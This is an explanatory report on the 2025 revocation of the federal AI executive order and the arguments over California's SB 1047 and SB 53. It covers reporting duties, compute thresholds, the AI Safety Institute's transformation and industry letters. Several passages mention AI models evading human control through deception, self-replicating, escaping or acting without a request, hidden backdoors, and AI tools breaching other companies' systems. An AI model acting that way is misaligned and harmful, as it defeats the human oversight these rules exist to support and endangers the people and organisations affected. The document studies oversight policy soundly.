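# The 2025 revocation of the federal AI executive order and California's case for SB 53

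## What were the federal order, the two California bills and the working group?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. It required the developers of the largest AI models to report to the federal government on their training plans, security and safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires such developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, exactly one year earlier.

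In 2024, while Biden's order was still in force, California legislators were already trying to regulate the same companies that SB 53 covers. Critics could object then that the federal government was already handling the matter. Some of SB 53's backers said, roughly, that the federal government withdrew and California stepped in. The order of events fits that account, but the 2024 effort leaves open how much the revocation changed.

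### Frontier models and the compute threshold

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are a subset of foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and which people can adapt to many tasks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 among its examples from March 2025; newer models have since overtaken all three. Frontier models worry legislators in large part because they are so general. A model that can help a biologist or a programmer may also help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and some researchers fear that a capable enough system could escape its developer's control.

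A law about frontier models has to give companies a way to tell whether it covers their models. Testing for dangerous abilities can't settle this before training, because there is no model yet to test. An early version of SB 1047 exempted developers who could certify, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer could find that out only by training the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the complaint at length in *SB 1047* (2024) and struck out the exemption.

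Training computation largely avoids the difficulty. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers by repeated arithmetic, and a developer can estimate the number of operations in advance once it has chosen the model's size and the amount of data. This number has also been a fair guide to capability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *SB 53* (2025) that progress had come mostly from "scaling", meaning more resources for training, so the frontier models at any given time are generally the ones that took the most computation to train. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a model or its developer falls under a rule.

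Biden's order and both California bills use the same main threshold, 10^26 operations. The order also required owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second to report to the government. At full capacity, a cluster of exactly that size would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum and would take longer. In June 2024, the Assembly committee examining SB 1047 estimated that the most advanced models were at roughly a tenth of the threshold, so the bill was aimed at models that nobody was yet known to have built. The European Union had set its own threshold at 10^25.

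The three measures use the figure differently. Biden's order applied it only until the Secretary of Commerce wrote fuller technical conditions, and set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 1047 covered a new model only if the computing power to train it also cost more than $100 million. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, in the count and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

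Computation remains an imperfect proxy for danger. Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model" by what it could do, such as making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon, but used the operation count as the practical trigger. Bommasani and colleagues noted that developers could now reach a given level of performance with less computation than before, and that newer models gain ability from extra computation while they run, which a count of training operations misses. They still thought compute thresholds were useful, but best suited to an easy first screening for developers that might deserve a closer look.

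### Executive orders, statutes and preemption

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the federal executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can withdraw it without one. Its legal force comes only from the Constitution or an existing statute. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial capacity, to have private companies report to the Department of Commerce.

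Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through an order that is mostly a list of 78 Biden-era actions to cancel, reproduced in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Executive Order 14110 is the 59th, between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. The opening statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, but not AI. Three days later Trump signed a second order, on AI alone, in which he told three of his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, according to the Federal Register (2025). The review was necessary because revoking an order does not automatically end every policy or office that agencies built while following it.

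A statute is a law that a legislature passes, usually with the signature of a president or governor. It stays in force until the legislature repeals or amends it or a court sets it aside. SB 53 is a statute, which CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) lists as Chapter 138 of California's laws of 2025. A future governor therefore cannot cancel it alone the way Trump cancelled Biden's order.

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Valid federal law prevails where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating an entire subject. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws but did not impose one before SB 53 became law, as the law firm Skadden noted in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

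### Who did what, and when

The federal AI Safety Institute tested frontier models by voluntary agreement with their developers. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new remit.

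State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both California bills. The first, SB 1047, would have required frontier developers to adopt plans to prevent catastrophes and to keep the ability to turn off models they controlled, and could have made them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

In the same month that he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to advise the state on how to govern AI. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which released a draft report in March 2025 and, after gathering comments, a final version in June. The group offered principles for state officials to use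 in writing a bill but declined to argue for or against any particular one.

SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, changed considerably in the Legislature. He introduced it on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) described a bill that still covered only a plan for a public computing cluster and protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. The 8 July version, which came three weeks after the working group's final report, also included duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents. When the bill passed in September, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented it as enacting the group's recommendations. It took effect on 1 January 2026, the date that the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) had given its clients.

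| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 18 March 2025 | The working group releases its draft report |
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
| 17 June 2025 | The working group publishes its final report |
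| 8 July 2025 | SB 53, as amended, has publication and incident-reporting duties |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

Biden's order was in force throughout the legislative fight over SB 1047. It was also in force when SB 53 was introduced, but Trump had already won the election, and the order was revoked thirteen days later. The working group began under Biden and reported under Trump. The revocation therefore came early enough to have influenced both the report and the final bill, but the dates cannot show that it did.

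Federal AI policy changed again after SB 53 took its final form, too late to inform California's 2025 debate over the bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In June 2026 he signed another, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which called for the design of a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from the Congressional Research Service, observed that some of the June order's tasks resemble those in Biden's revoked order.

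### The two arguments

In 2024, opponents of state regulation could object that it would duplicate federal work. The strongest version of this duplication objection was that the federal government already collected safety information from frontier developers and had the specialists to judge it, so a separate state regime for the same companies and risks would add cost and conflicting standards without making anyone safer. Newsom (2024) came close to part of this argument in *SB 1047 Veto Message* when he pointed to the guidance that the AI Safety Institute was then writing, although he rejected the idea that California had no role.

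The federal-gap argument for SB 53 is that no federal law makes frontier developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, so a state that has a duty to protect its residents and is home to most of the leading companies should require disclosure until Congress acts. The Office of the Governor of California summarizes this argument in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) by saying that SB 53 "fills this gap".

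The word "gap" can refer to two different things. One is the loss of the federal reporting duties that rested on Biden's Executive Order 14110 until January 2025. The other is the lack of any act of Congress on frontier AI safety, which was already missing in 2023 and which Newsom had mentioned in his veto message four months before the revocation. Someone who meant the second gap could have made the same argument while the order was still in force.

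## What did federal oversight cover, and what ended in 2025?

Executive Order 14110 fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Most of them assign tasks to federal agencies, such as a Treasury report on AI and the security of banks and pilot projects in cyber defence. The reporting duties for frontier developers are all in section 4.2, and the core of that section fits on one page.

### Who had to report, and what

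Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to impose the reporting duties on AI companies within 90 days, by 28 January 2024, rather than imposing them himself. The duties applied to any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one, so they could begin before training started.

The definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that performed well at dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Biden gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to the version it sold.

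In practice, the number of computing operations used to train a model determined who had to report. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but it was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences. The order gives no reason for the difference, but biological models tend to be much smaller than chatbots and more directly relevant to biological weapons.

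Developers above the threshold had to give the federal government three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis":

- **Training:** any current or planned training of such models, and the physical and digital protections around it.
- **Weights:** who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them. The weights are the parameters of the model, and a thief who copies them has the model.
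- **Red-team results:** how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives. In red-teaming, testers look for flaws in a system, often by acting as attackers.

Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they didn't train models themselves. The government could have learned from these reports where someone might train a frontier model before anyone had announced one.

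The red-team requirement depended on guidance that did not exist when Biden signed the order. He gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write it. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying itself or spreading.

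The legal authority for this oversight was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information from companies to study whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that this authority includes requiring reports, inspecting a company's books and premises, and taking sworn testimony.

Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Biden used a different legal basis for this provision, his emergency economic powers. His message to Congress, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, described it as a response to malicious cyber activity. The regulations would not bind cloud companies until Commerce finalized them.

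### What section 4.2 left out

Section 4.2 set no safety standard. It named no acceptable level of risk and required no model safeguards. It is doubtful that it even required companies to run tests. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, described the section as imposing "AI model testing and reporting requirements". The section clearly required reporting, but the interim duty covered only tests "that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had nothing to report on that subject. The wording for the period after NIST's guidance, which covers performance in "relevant" testing based on that guidance, is more ambiguous, but it still requires results and does not clearly order the tests.

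Companies also did not have to publish anything. The Defense Production Act bars the government from disclosing information it collects this way, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. Researchers, journalists and the public had no right to see the reports companies sent to federal officials, and section 4.2 did not give state governments access either.

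Section 4.2 gave no one the power to stop a release. A developer could have told the Commerce Department that its new model helped novices make a pathogen, released the model the next morning, and still have complied. Officials would at least have known about the danger and could have looked for another law to use.

After the revocation, the federal government could still restrict AI models under other laws. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the Trump administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, citing national security, and that the company disabled both for all customers. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that by 1 July the government was preparing to lift the controls. Export-control law does not depend on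 Biden's order, so the revocation reduced what the government was entitled to know about AI models but did not weaken its power to impose these controls.

### One survey and an unfinished rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that handles export controls and industry surveys, carried out section 4.2. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models.

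The bureau already had general rules for surveys of industry, in Part 702 of the federal regulations on commerce, so it did not need a new regulation for this. Those rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Title 15*, include a section on the duty to comply and another on the consequences of not complying.

The federal government received at least one round of company reports under Biden's order. In its proposed rule of September 2024, the bureau wrote that it had "collected information" through the survey, and it set out different treatment for companies that had already submitted complete answers. The bureau did not name the companies that replied or say how many did, and the confidentiality rule keeps their answers secret. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the answers were detailed or whether any official acted on them.

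A single survey is a poor way to collect information "on an ongoing basis", and the bureau proposed a permanent system on 11 September 2024, eighteen days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The proposed rule in the Federal Register would have worked like this:

1. Four times a year, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months.
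2. The bureau would reply with detailed questions on the subjects in section 4.2, and on anything else about safety, reliability or national security that concerned it.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to any request for clarification.
4. A company whose activity had stopped would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop writing.

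The bureau changed Biden's technical conditions in two ways. A cluster would count only if its machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100. The bureau also left the biological models with the lower threshold for a separate survey, so even a final version of the rule would not have covered them.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It noted that the model threshold was higher than the computation behind "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for all respondents. Split equally among 15 companies, that would have been about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. Even so, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) that the bureau had not justified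 quarterly reports, and asked for annual ones.

Because the Defense Production Act concerns industrial capacity, the bureau had to justify AI safety reporting as a matter of military supply. It argued that manufacturers of aircraft and signals equipment were starting to build AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. The bureau addressed danger to the public mainly in the last part of its argument, that adversaries or terrorists might use the models to make weapons. This is a real reason to want red-team results, but it is a narrower purpose than protecting the public from AI in general, and it is consistent with the rule's confidentiality.

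In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the information vital for ensuring that AI meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the proposed rule contained only questions and no such standards.

The bureau accepted comments until 11 October 2024 and never finished the rule. Its new requirements would have become section 702.7 of the federal regulations, but in July 2026 the version on eCFR still ended at section 702.6. Among trackers of government documents, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) recorded the rule as not finalized when it copied the text in November 2024, and FR Tracker's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal after comments had closed. The bureau does not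 appear to have published a formal withdrawal, and the proposal seems to have lapsed.

### What the revocation ended

When Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, he ended the instruction to the Secretary of Commerce and, with it, developers' duty to keep the government informed. Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days later, started a review of earlier agency work and called for a new AI action plan. It did not replace the reporting duty in section 4.2 of the revoked order.

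Trump's revocation ended the president's instruction to survey AI developers, but not the underlying power to do so. In the proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security had traced its authority to the Defense Production Act, through a 2012 order by President Barack Obama that delegated the relevant powers to the Commerce Department. The act and the 2012 order both remained in place, and the bureau still tells companies in other industries that the act requires them to answer its surveys. On that reasoning, the Secretary of Commerce could have sent AI developers another mandatory survey in February 2025 without a vote in Congress.

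How much federal oversight was lost in 2025 depends on whether one counts oversight that was about to begin. In January 2025 the federal government had a draft rule and the year-old answers to one survey. It had no working system of quarterly reports, so it would be wrong to say that Trump "dismantled" one.

But the survey was the federal government's only mandatory source of information about frontier models specifically, and the bureau expected the reporting duty to cover more companies as AI advanced. The California Assembly committee estimated that in mid-2024 the best models were at roughly a tenth of the threshold, so the duty ended around the time it might have started to have a practical effect.

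### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Section 4.1 of the order directed NIST to write guidance on red-teaming and on managing the risks of frontier models, but it did not mention an AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department set up the institute inside NIST to do this kind of work and to test models.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that, according to the Congressional Research Service, allowed NIST to examine each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements went further than section 4.2 by letting government staff examine a model themselves instead of reading the developer's account of its own tests. They were weaker in that they were voluntary, did not include every frontier developer, and did not provide for making the tests public.

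Neither the institute nor the agreements depended on the reporting duties in section 4.2, so the revocation did not close the institute, but its position was uncertain. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported at the end of May that the institute had been "bracing for changes" since Trump took office and had been left out of an AI summit in Paris. One source who had seen an early draft of the announcement said the institute would keep largely the same responsibilities under its new name.

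On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". At an industry event that evening, he described the centre as a place where people would "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards". The host's write-up, Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), described Trump as "closing" the institute. This is misleading, because the department's statement describes a reform of the existing body, which would stay within NIST.

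The statement's list of tasks breaks with the past much less than Lutnick's language does. CAISI would still write guidelines, help industry with voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models for dangerous abilities. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) likewise described a shift towards AI's commercial potential alongside continued evaluation of safety and vulnerabilities.

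The emphasis did change, in at least three ways. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's definition of a dangerous model had also included one that escaped human control through deception, which the new list doesn't mention, though "such as" leaves room for it. The centre gained the substantial task of assessing foreign AI, including hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems. It was also to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is closer to trade policy than to testing.

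The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that CAISI work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, much as the old institute had done. It also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk management framework. Federal testing of frontier models thus kept official support under Trump, at least for risks he classed as national security matters.

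Developers' legal position did not change in June 2025, because they were free to cooperate or refuse both before and after. Any argument that something important was lost has to rest on priorities, staff and companies' willingness to cooperate, which are harder to document than the repeal of a legal duty.

### Federal testing up to late 2026

Federal interest in frontier models grew again in 2026, mainly because of their hacking abilities. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 called for classified tests to determine which models needed attention. Under a voluntary scheme, the government would get up to 30 days of access to a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. An earlier outline had suggested 90 days, and the final text expressly ruled out requiring a licence or prior approval, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement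 last month* (2026).

The scheme gave much of the work to security agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was one of the bodies responsible for the classified tests. The Congressional Research Service saw a continuing shift from AI safety towards the security of AI systems, and warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part. In August an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

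The administration settled the details of the voluntary cybersecurity tests at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A White House official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them under freedom-of-information law.

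CAISI was still testing models during this period but published less. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) says that in June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. However, the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. Other parts of NIST also kept working on measurement. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July the institute announced a platform with exclusive test data for grading models in selected areas.

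That page also shows the centre's third name. Mostly the wording changed, since the list of tasks is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".

The centre's independence and capacity are in more doubt than its remit. A November 2026 Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), described a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The White House had also recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' version, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026).

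By late 2026, the federal government was again asking for early access to frontier models and had shown that it could force one off the market. Frontier developers still had no standing federal duty like the one in section 4.2. The California legislators who voted on SB 53 in September 2025 knew none of this, so a fair inventory of federal oversight for their debate has to stop at that date.

### The inventory in September 2025

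The table compares September 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, with September 2025, when he signed SB 53. The compulsory reports ended with the order. The quarterly rule never took effect, although it is often counted with them. Voluntary testing and guidance continued with different priorities, and the general power to survey industry did not change.

| Federal function | Legal basis | September 2024 | September 2025 |
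|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports on training, weights and red-team results | Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, under the Defense Production Act | In force; the bureau had collected one round of answers by survey | Duty ended |
| Reports on large computing clusters | Section 4.2, under the Defense Production Act | In force; the survey had gone to model developers, not to all cluster owners | Duty ended |
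| Quarterly reporting system | Proposed section 702.7 of the commerce regulations | Proposed on 11 September, open for comment | Rule never took effect |
| Reports on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services | Section 4.2, under emergency economic powers | Commerce had instructions to propose regulations | Instruction ended |
| Testing of frontier models before and after release | Voluntary agreements with NIST | New agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary work redirected towards national security and foreign AI |
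| Guidance on red-teaming and risk management | Section 4.1 of the order, carried out by NIST | In preparation at the AI Safety Institute | Voluntary work redirected; CAISI writes guidelines and helps with industry standards |
| Mandatory surveys of industry | Defense Production Act and Part 702 of the commerce regulations | Available, and used for AI in January 2024 | Still available, with no presidential instruction to use it for frontier AI |

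## Did SB 1047 duplicate federal oversight?

By August 2024 the federal government had surveyed frontier developers once, and the AI Safety Institute was writing guidance for them. Opponents of SB 1047 cited this kind of work when they asked California to hold back. They made three arguments, often in the same letter. The first was that the bill would repeat what the federal government was already doing. The second was that it came too early, because federal experts had not finished the standards companies would need to comply. The third was that dangers like AI-assisted biological weapons were a federal matter, whether or not the federal government had acted yet.

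These arguments depend on different evidence. Readers can check for duplication by comparing the bill with the federal programme. Whether California should have waited depends on what the federal government was likely to produce, and whether states should handle these dangers at all depends partly on who has the expertise.

### The letters of August 2024

Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Senator Wiener on 7 August to object that the bill required companies to follow guidance from industry and NIST "which does not yet exist" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also wrote that no standardized test could show a developer with confidence whether a model could cause a "critical harm", the bill's term for disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did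 at least $500 million of damage. On 9 August, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) repeated her point about the missing guidance in almost the same words.

Lofgren objected that the federal work was too incomplete for a state to build on, which is close to the opposite of saying that SB 1047 duplicated it.

On 15 August Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. GovTech called this unusual, since members of Congress seldom intervene in state legislation. According to Roll Call (2024), the group emphasized the likely damage to open-source software, meaning models anyone can download and modify, and doubted that developers could certify what their users would do. In a statement the next day, reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and pointed to the work of a bipartisan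 House task force on AI.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued more directly for federal control in a 19 August letter to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the California Assembly. (Anna Eshoo was another of the eight.) They wrote that on some subjects states "should defer to the federal legislative efforts", and that SB 1047 dealt with such subjects. They did not oppose state law in general, and recalled defending California's privacy and clean-air rules against federal preemption.

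The federal "efforts" Lofgren and Eshoo listed were fifteen committee hearings since 2019, NIST's framework for managing AI risk, and further rules that agencies and Congress were "contemplating". They also mentioned existing federal controls on the physical means of making weapons. They named no federal duty on AI developers that the bill would repeat.

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that rules for frontier models affect national security and that the federal agencies have the expertise to make them (OpenAI, 2024). He also warned that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists and leave everyone with fewer. States could still legislate, he said, on deepfakes, data centres and bias in hiring.

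Kwon listed more federal activity than anyone else, but little of it was binding. He cited international declarations, the voluntary safety commitments AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, and Biden's order. He also said that lawmakers had presented bills "to regulate frontier AI models", and named three that OpenAI supported. As he described them, none of the three would regulate frontier developers. One would give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another would widen access to AI research tools, and the third was about education.

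Kwon wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" Biden's executive order and that the order included "a series of voluntary commitments". Companies do not sign on to executive orders, and the reporting duties in section 4.2 were compulsory. Kwon never mentioned those duties, although they were the best evidence for the claim that the federal government was already dealing with the issue.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce explicitly claimed duplication in a letter to Newsom dated 22 August, *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). It wrote that the bill's requirements "are premature, and would duplicate the federal efforts", but did not say which requirements would duplicate which efforts.

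It is also hard to see why a state requirement would be "premature" if it would "duplicate" a federal one that already exists. The two objections are consistent only if the federal equivalent is still to come, which makes them a prediction about future standards. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) took roughly that position in a joint letter with the Consumer Technology Association on 30 August. The groups wanted "federally coordinated efforts" to remain the backbone of AI safety, and said leading companies were already working with the AI Safety Institute while the science of measuring risk was at an early stage.

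Other opponents attacked the bill for going much further than existing law. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies complained to Newsom about shutdown mandates, customer checks and "untenable liability risks". In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a separate coalition objected that some of the bill's mandates exceeded even those of the European Union's AI Act. These organizations are separate from the U.S. Chamber, but their complaints that SB 1047 was unusually strict are still evidence against the complaint that it was redundant.

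### The duties compared

SB 1047 and Biden's order used the same compute threshold for models, so they covered much the same companies. The bill's final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also used the order's capacity threshold for computing clusters. Both measures addressed similar dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models acting beyond human control. Someone who compared only the scope of the two measures could easily conclude that California was copying the federal government.

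SB 1047's requirements for companies were quite different from those of the federal programme. The table compares the two as they stood in September 2024, when Newsom made his decision.

| SB 1047 | Federal programme, September 2024 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Write and follow a safety protocol before training, and publish it with redactions | Confidential reports on security and safety measures; voluntary NIST guidance | Overlapping |
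| Have a procedure for testing whether a model could cause critical harm | Reports on the results of tests; voluntary testing with the AI Safety Institute | Overlapping |
| Be able to shut down training and any models the developer controls | No such duty | Absent |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such duty | Absent |
| Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 | No such duty | Absent |
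| Report safety incidents to the state Attorney General | No separate duty to report incidents | Absent |
| Face a lawsuit by the Attorney General, with possible penalties | Consequences for failing to answer the survey, not for causing harm | Absent, except for failure to report |
| Check customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model | Reports on the clusters themselves; planned rules on foreign cloud customers | Overlapping |

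No row in the table lists identical requirements, but those for testing and security are the closest. Under section 4.2, a developer told the Commerce Department how it protected its model's weights and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Under SB 1047, it would have described its protections and testing procedure in a protocol, published a redacted copy, and shown the Attorney General the full version on request. The same staff would probably have written both documents, using many of the same facts. That is a burden, though probably a modest one for companies that spend over $100 million on computing power for a single model.

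Section 4.2 of the executive order required a company to report what protections it had. SB 1047 would have required the company to have reasonable protections and, unlike section 4.2, would have barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

The cluster rules overlapped in a more limited way. The federal government wanted to know where large clusters were, while California wanted their operators to know which customers were using them. A June version of the bill, analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have made operators record those customers' identities and business purposes and keep the records for seven years. Biden had told the Commerce Department to propose similar rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies. If the department had finished those rules, a cloud company renting a large cluster to a foreign developer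 might have had to carry out two overlapping identity checks. This is the bill's best example of possible duplication, but opponents gave it little emphasis in their letters to Sacramento. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the customer checks as "extremely intrusive".

The answer is least clear for incident reporting. Incidents under the bill included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting without a user's request. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* gives the deadline for reporting them as 72 hours. A company might eventually have disclosed a theft in its answers to the Commerce Department, since section 4.2 of the order covered who held the weights. But the order set no deadline for reporting a theft, and a near miss inside a laboratory might never have been reported.

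SB 1047's penalties had no real federal counterpart. The June version would have let the Attorney General seek up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

Even where the overlap was greatest, California could not simply have used the federal reports, because they were confidential. Describing its security to two governments is duplication for a company, but a state official who has never seen the federal report has no other way to learn what that security is.

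The claim that SB 1047 would have repeated existing federal duties is therefore mostly wrong. It is true of some of the paperwork, but not of the provisions that made the bill controversial.

### Unfinished standards and federal expertise

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, replied to Pelosi and the eight House members in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi wrote that the bill did not require companies to follow NIST guidance, and that NIST had already released guidance in July 2024. The July document was a draft, so Lofgren was right that the final guidance did not exist. She had a weaker case for treating that guidance as essential to the bill.

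In June the bill required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version replaced this central test with "reasonable care". It is hard to give assurance of a result that nobody knows how to measure. Courts judge reasonable care by asking what a sensible company would have done with the knowledge available at the time, and they do this for new technologies without waiting for an official standard. Lofgren wrote her first letter before the August amendments. On 19 August she and Eshoo welcomed the changes and singled out the new public reporting requirements as an improvement, but they still thought the science was too immature for the bill.

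SB 1047 would have required developers to write their safety protocols precisely enough for an outsider to check whether they had followed them. An auditor could have done that without a national standard, but could not easily have judged whether the protocol itself was good. A company could in principle have passed every audit while following a poor plan.

The state and federal rules were unlikely to conflict directly. NIST's guidance was voluntary, so a company could always follow California's rules where the two differed. The bill also let companies redact information that federal law made confidential. The more likely problem was that California would push companies to waste effort on tests that NIST later judged useless. The Assembly committee's staff expected little of this, writing that the bill's risk assessments would "broadly align with national and international guidelines" and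 with what developers already claimed to do.

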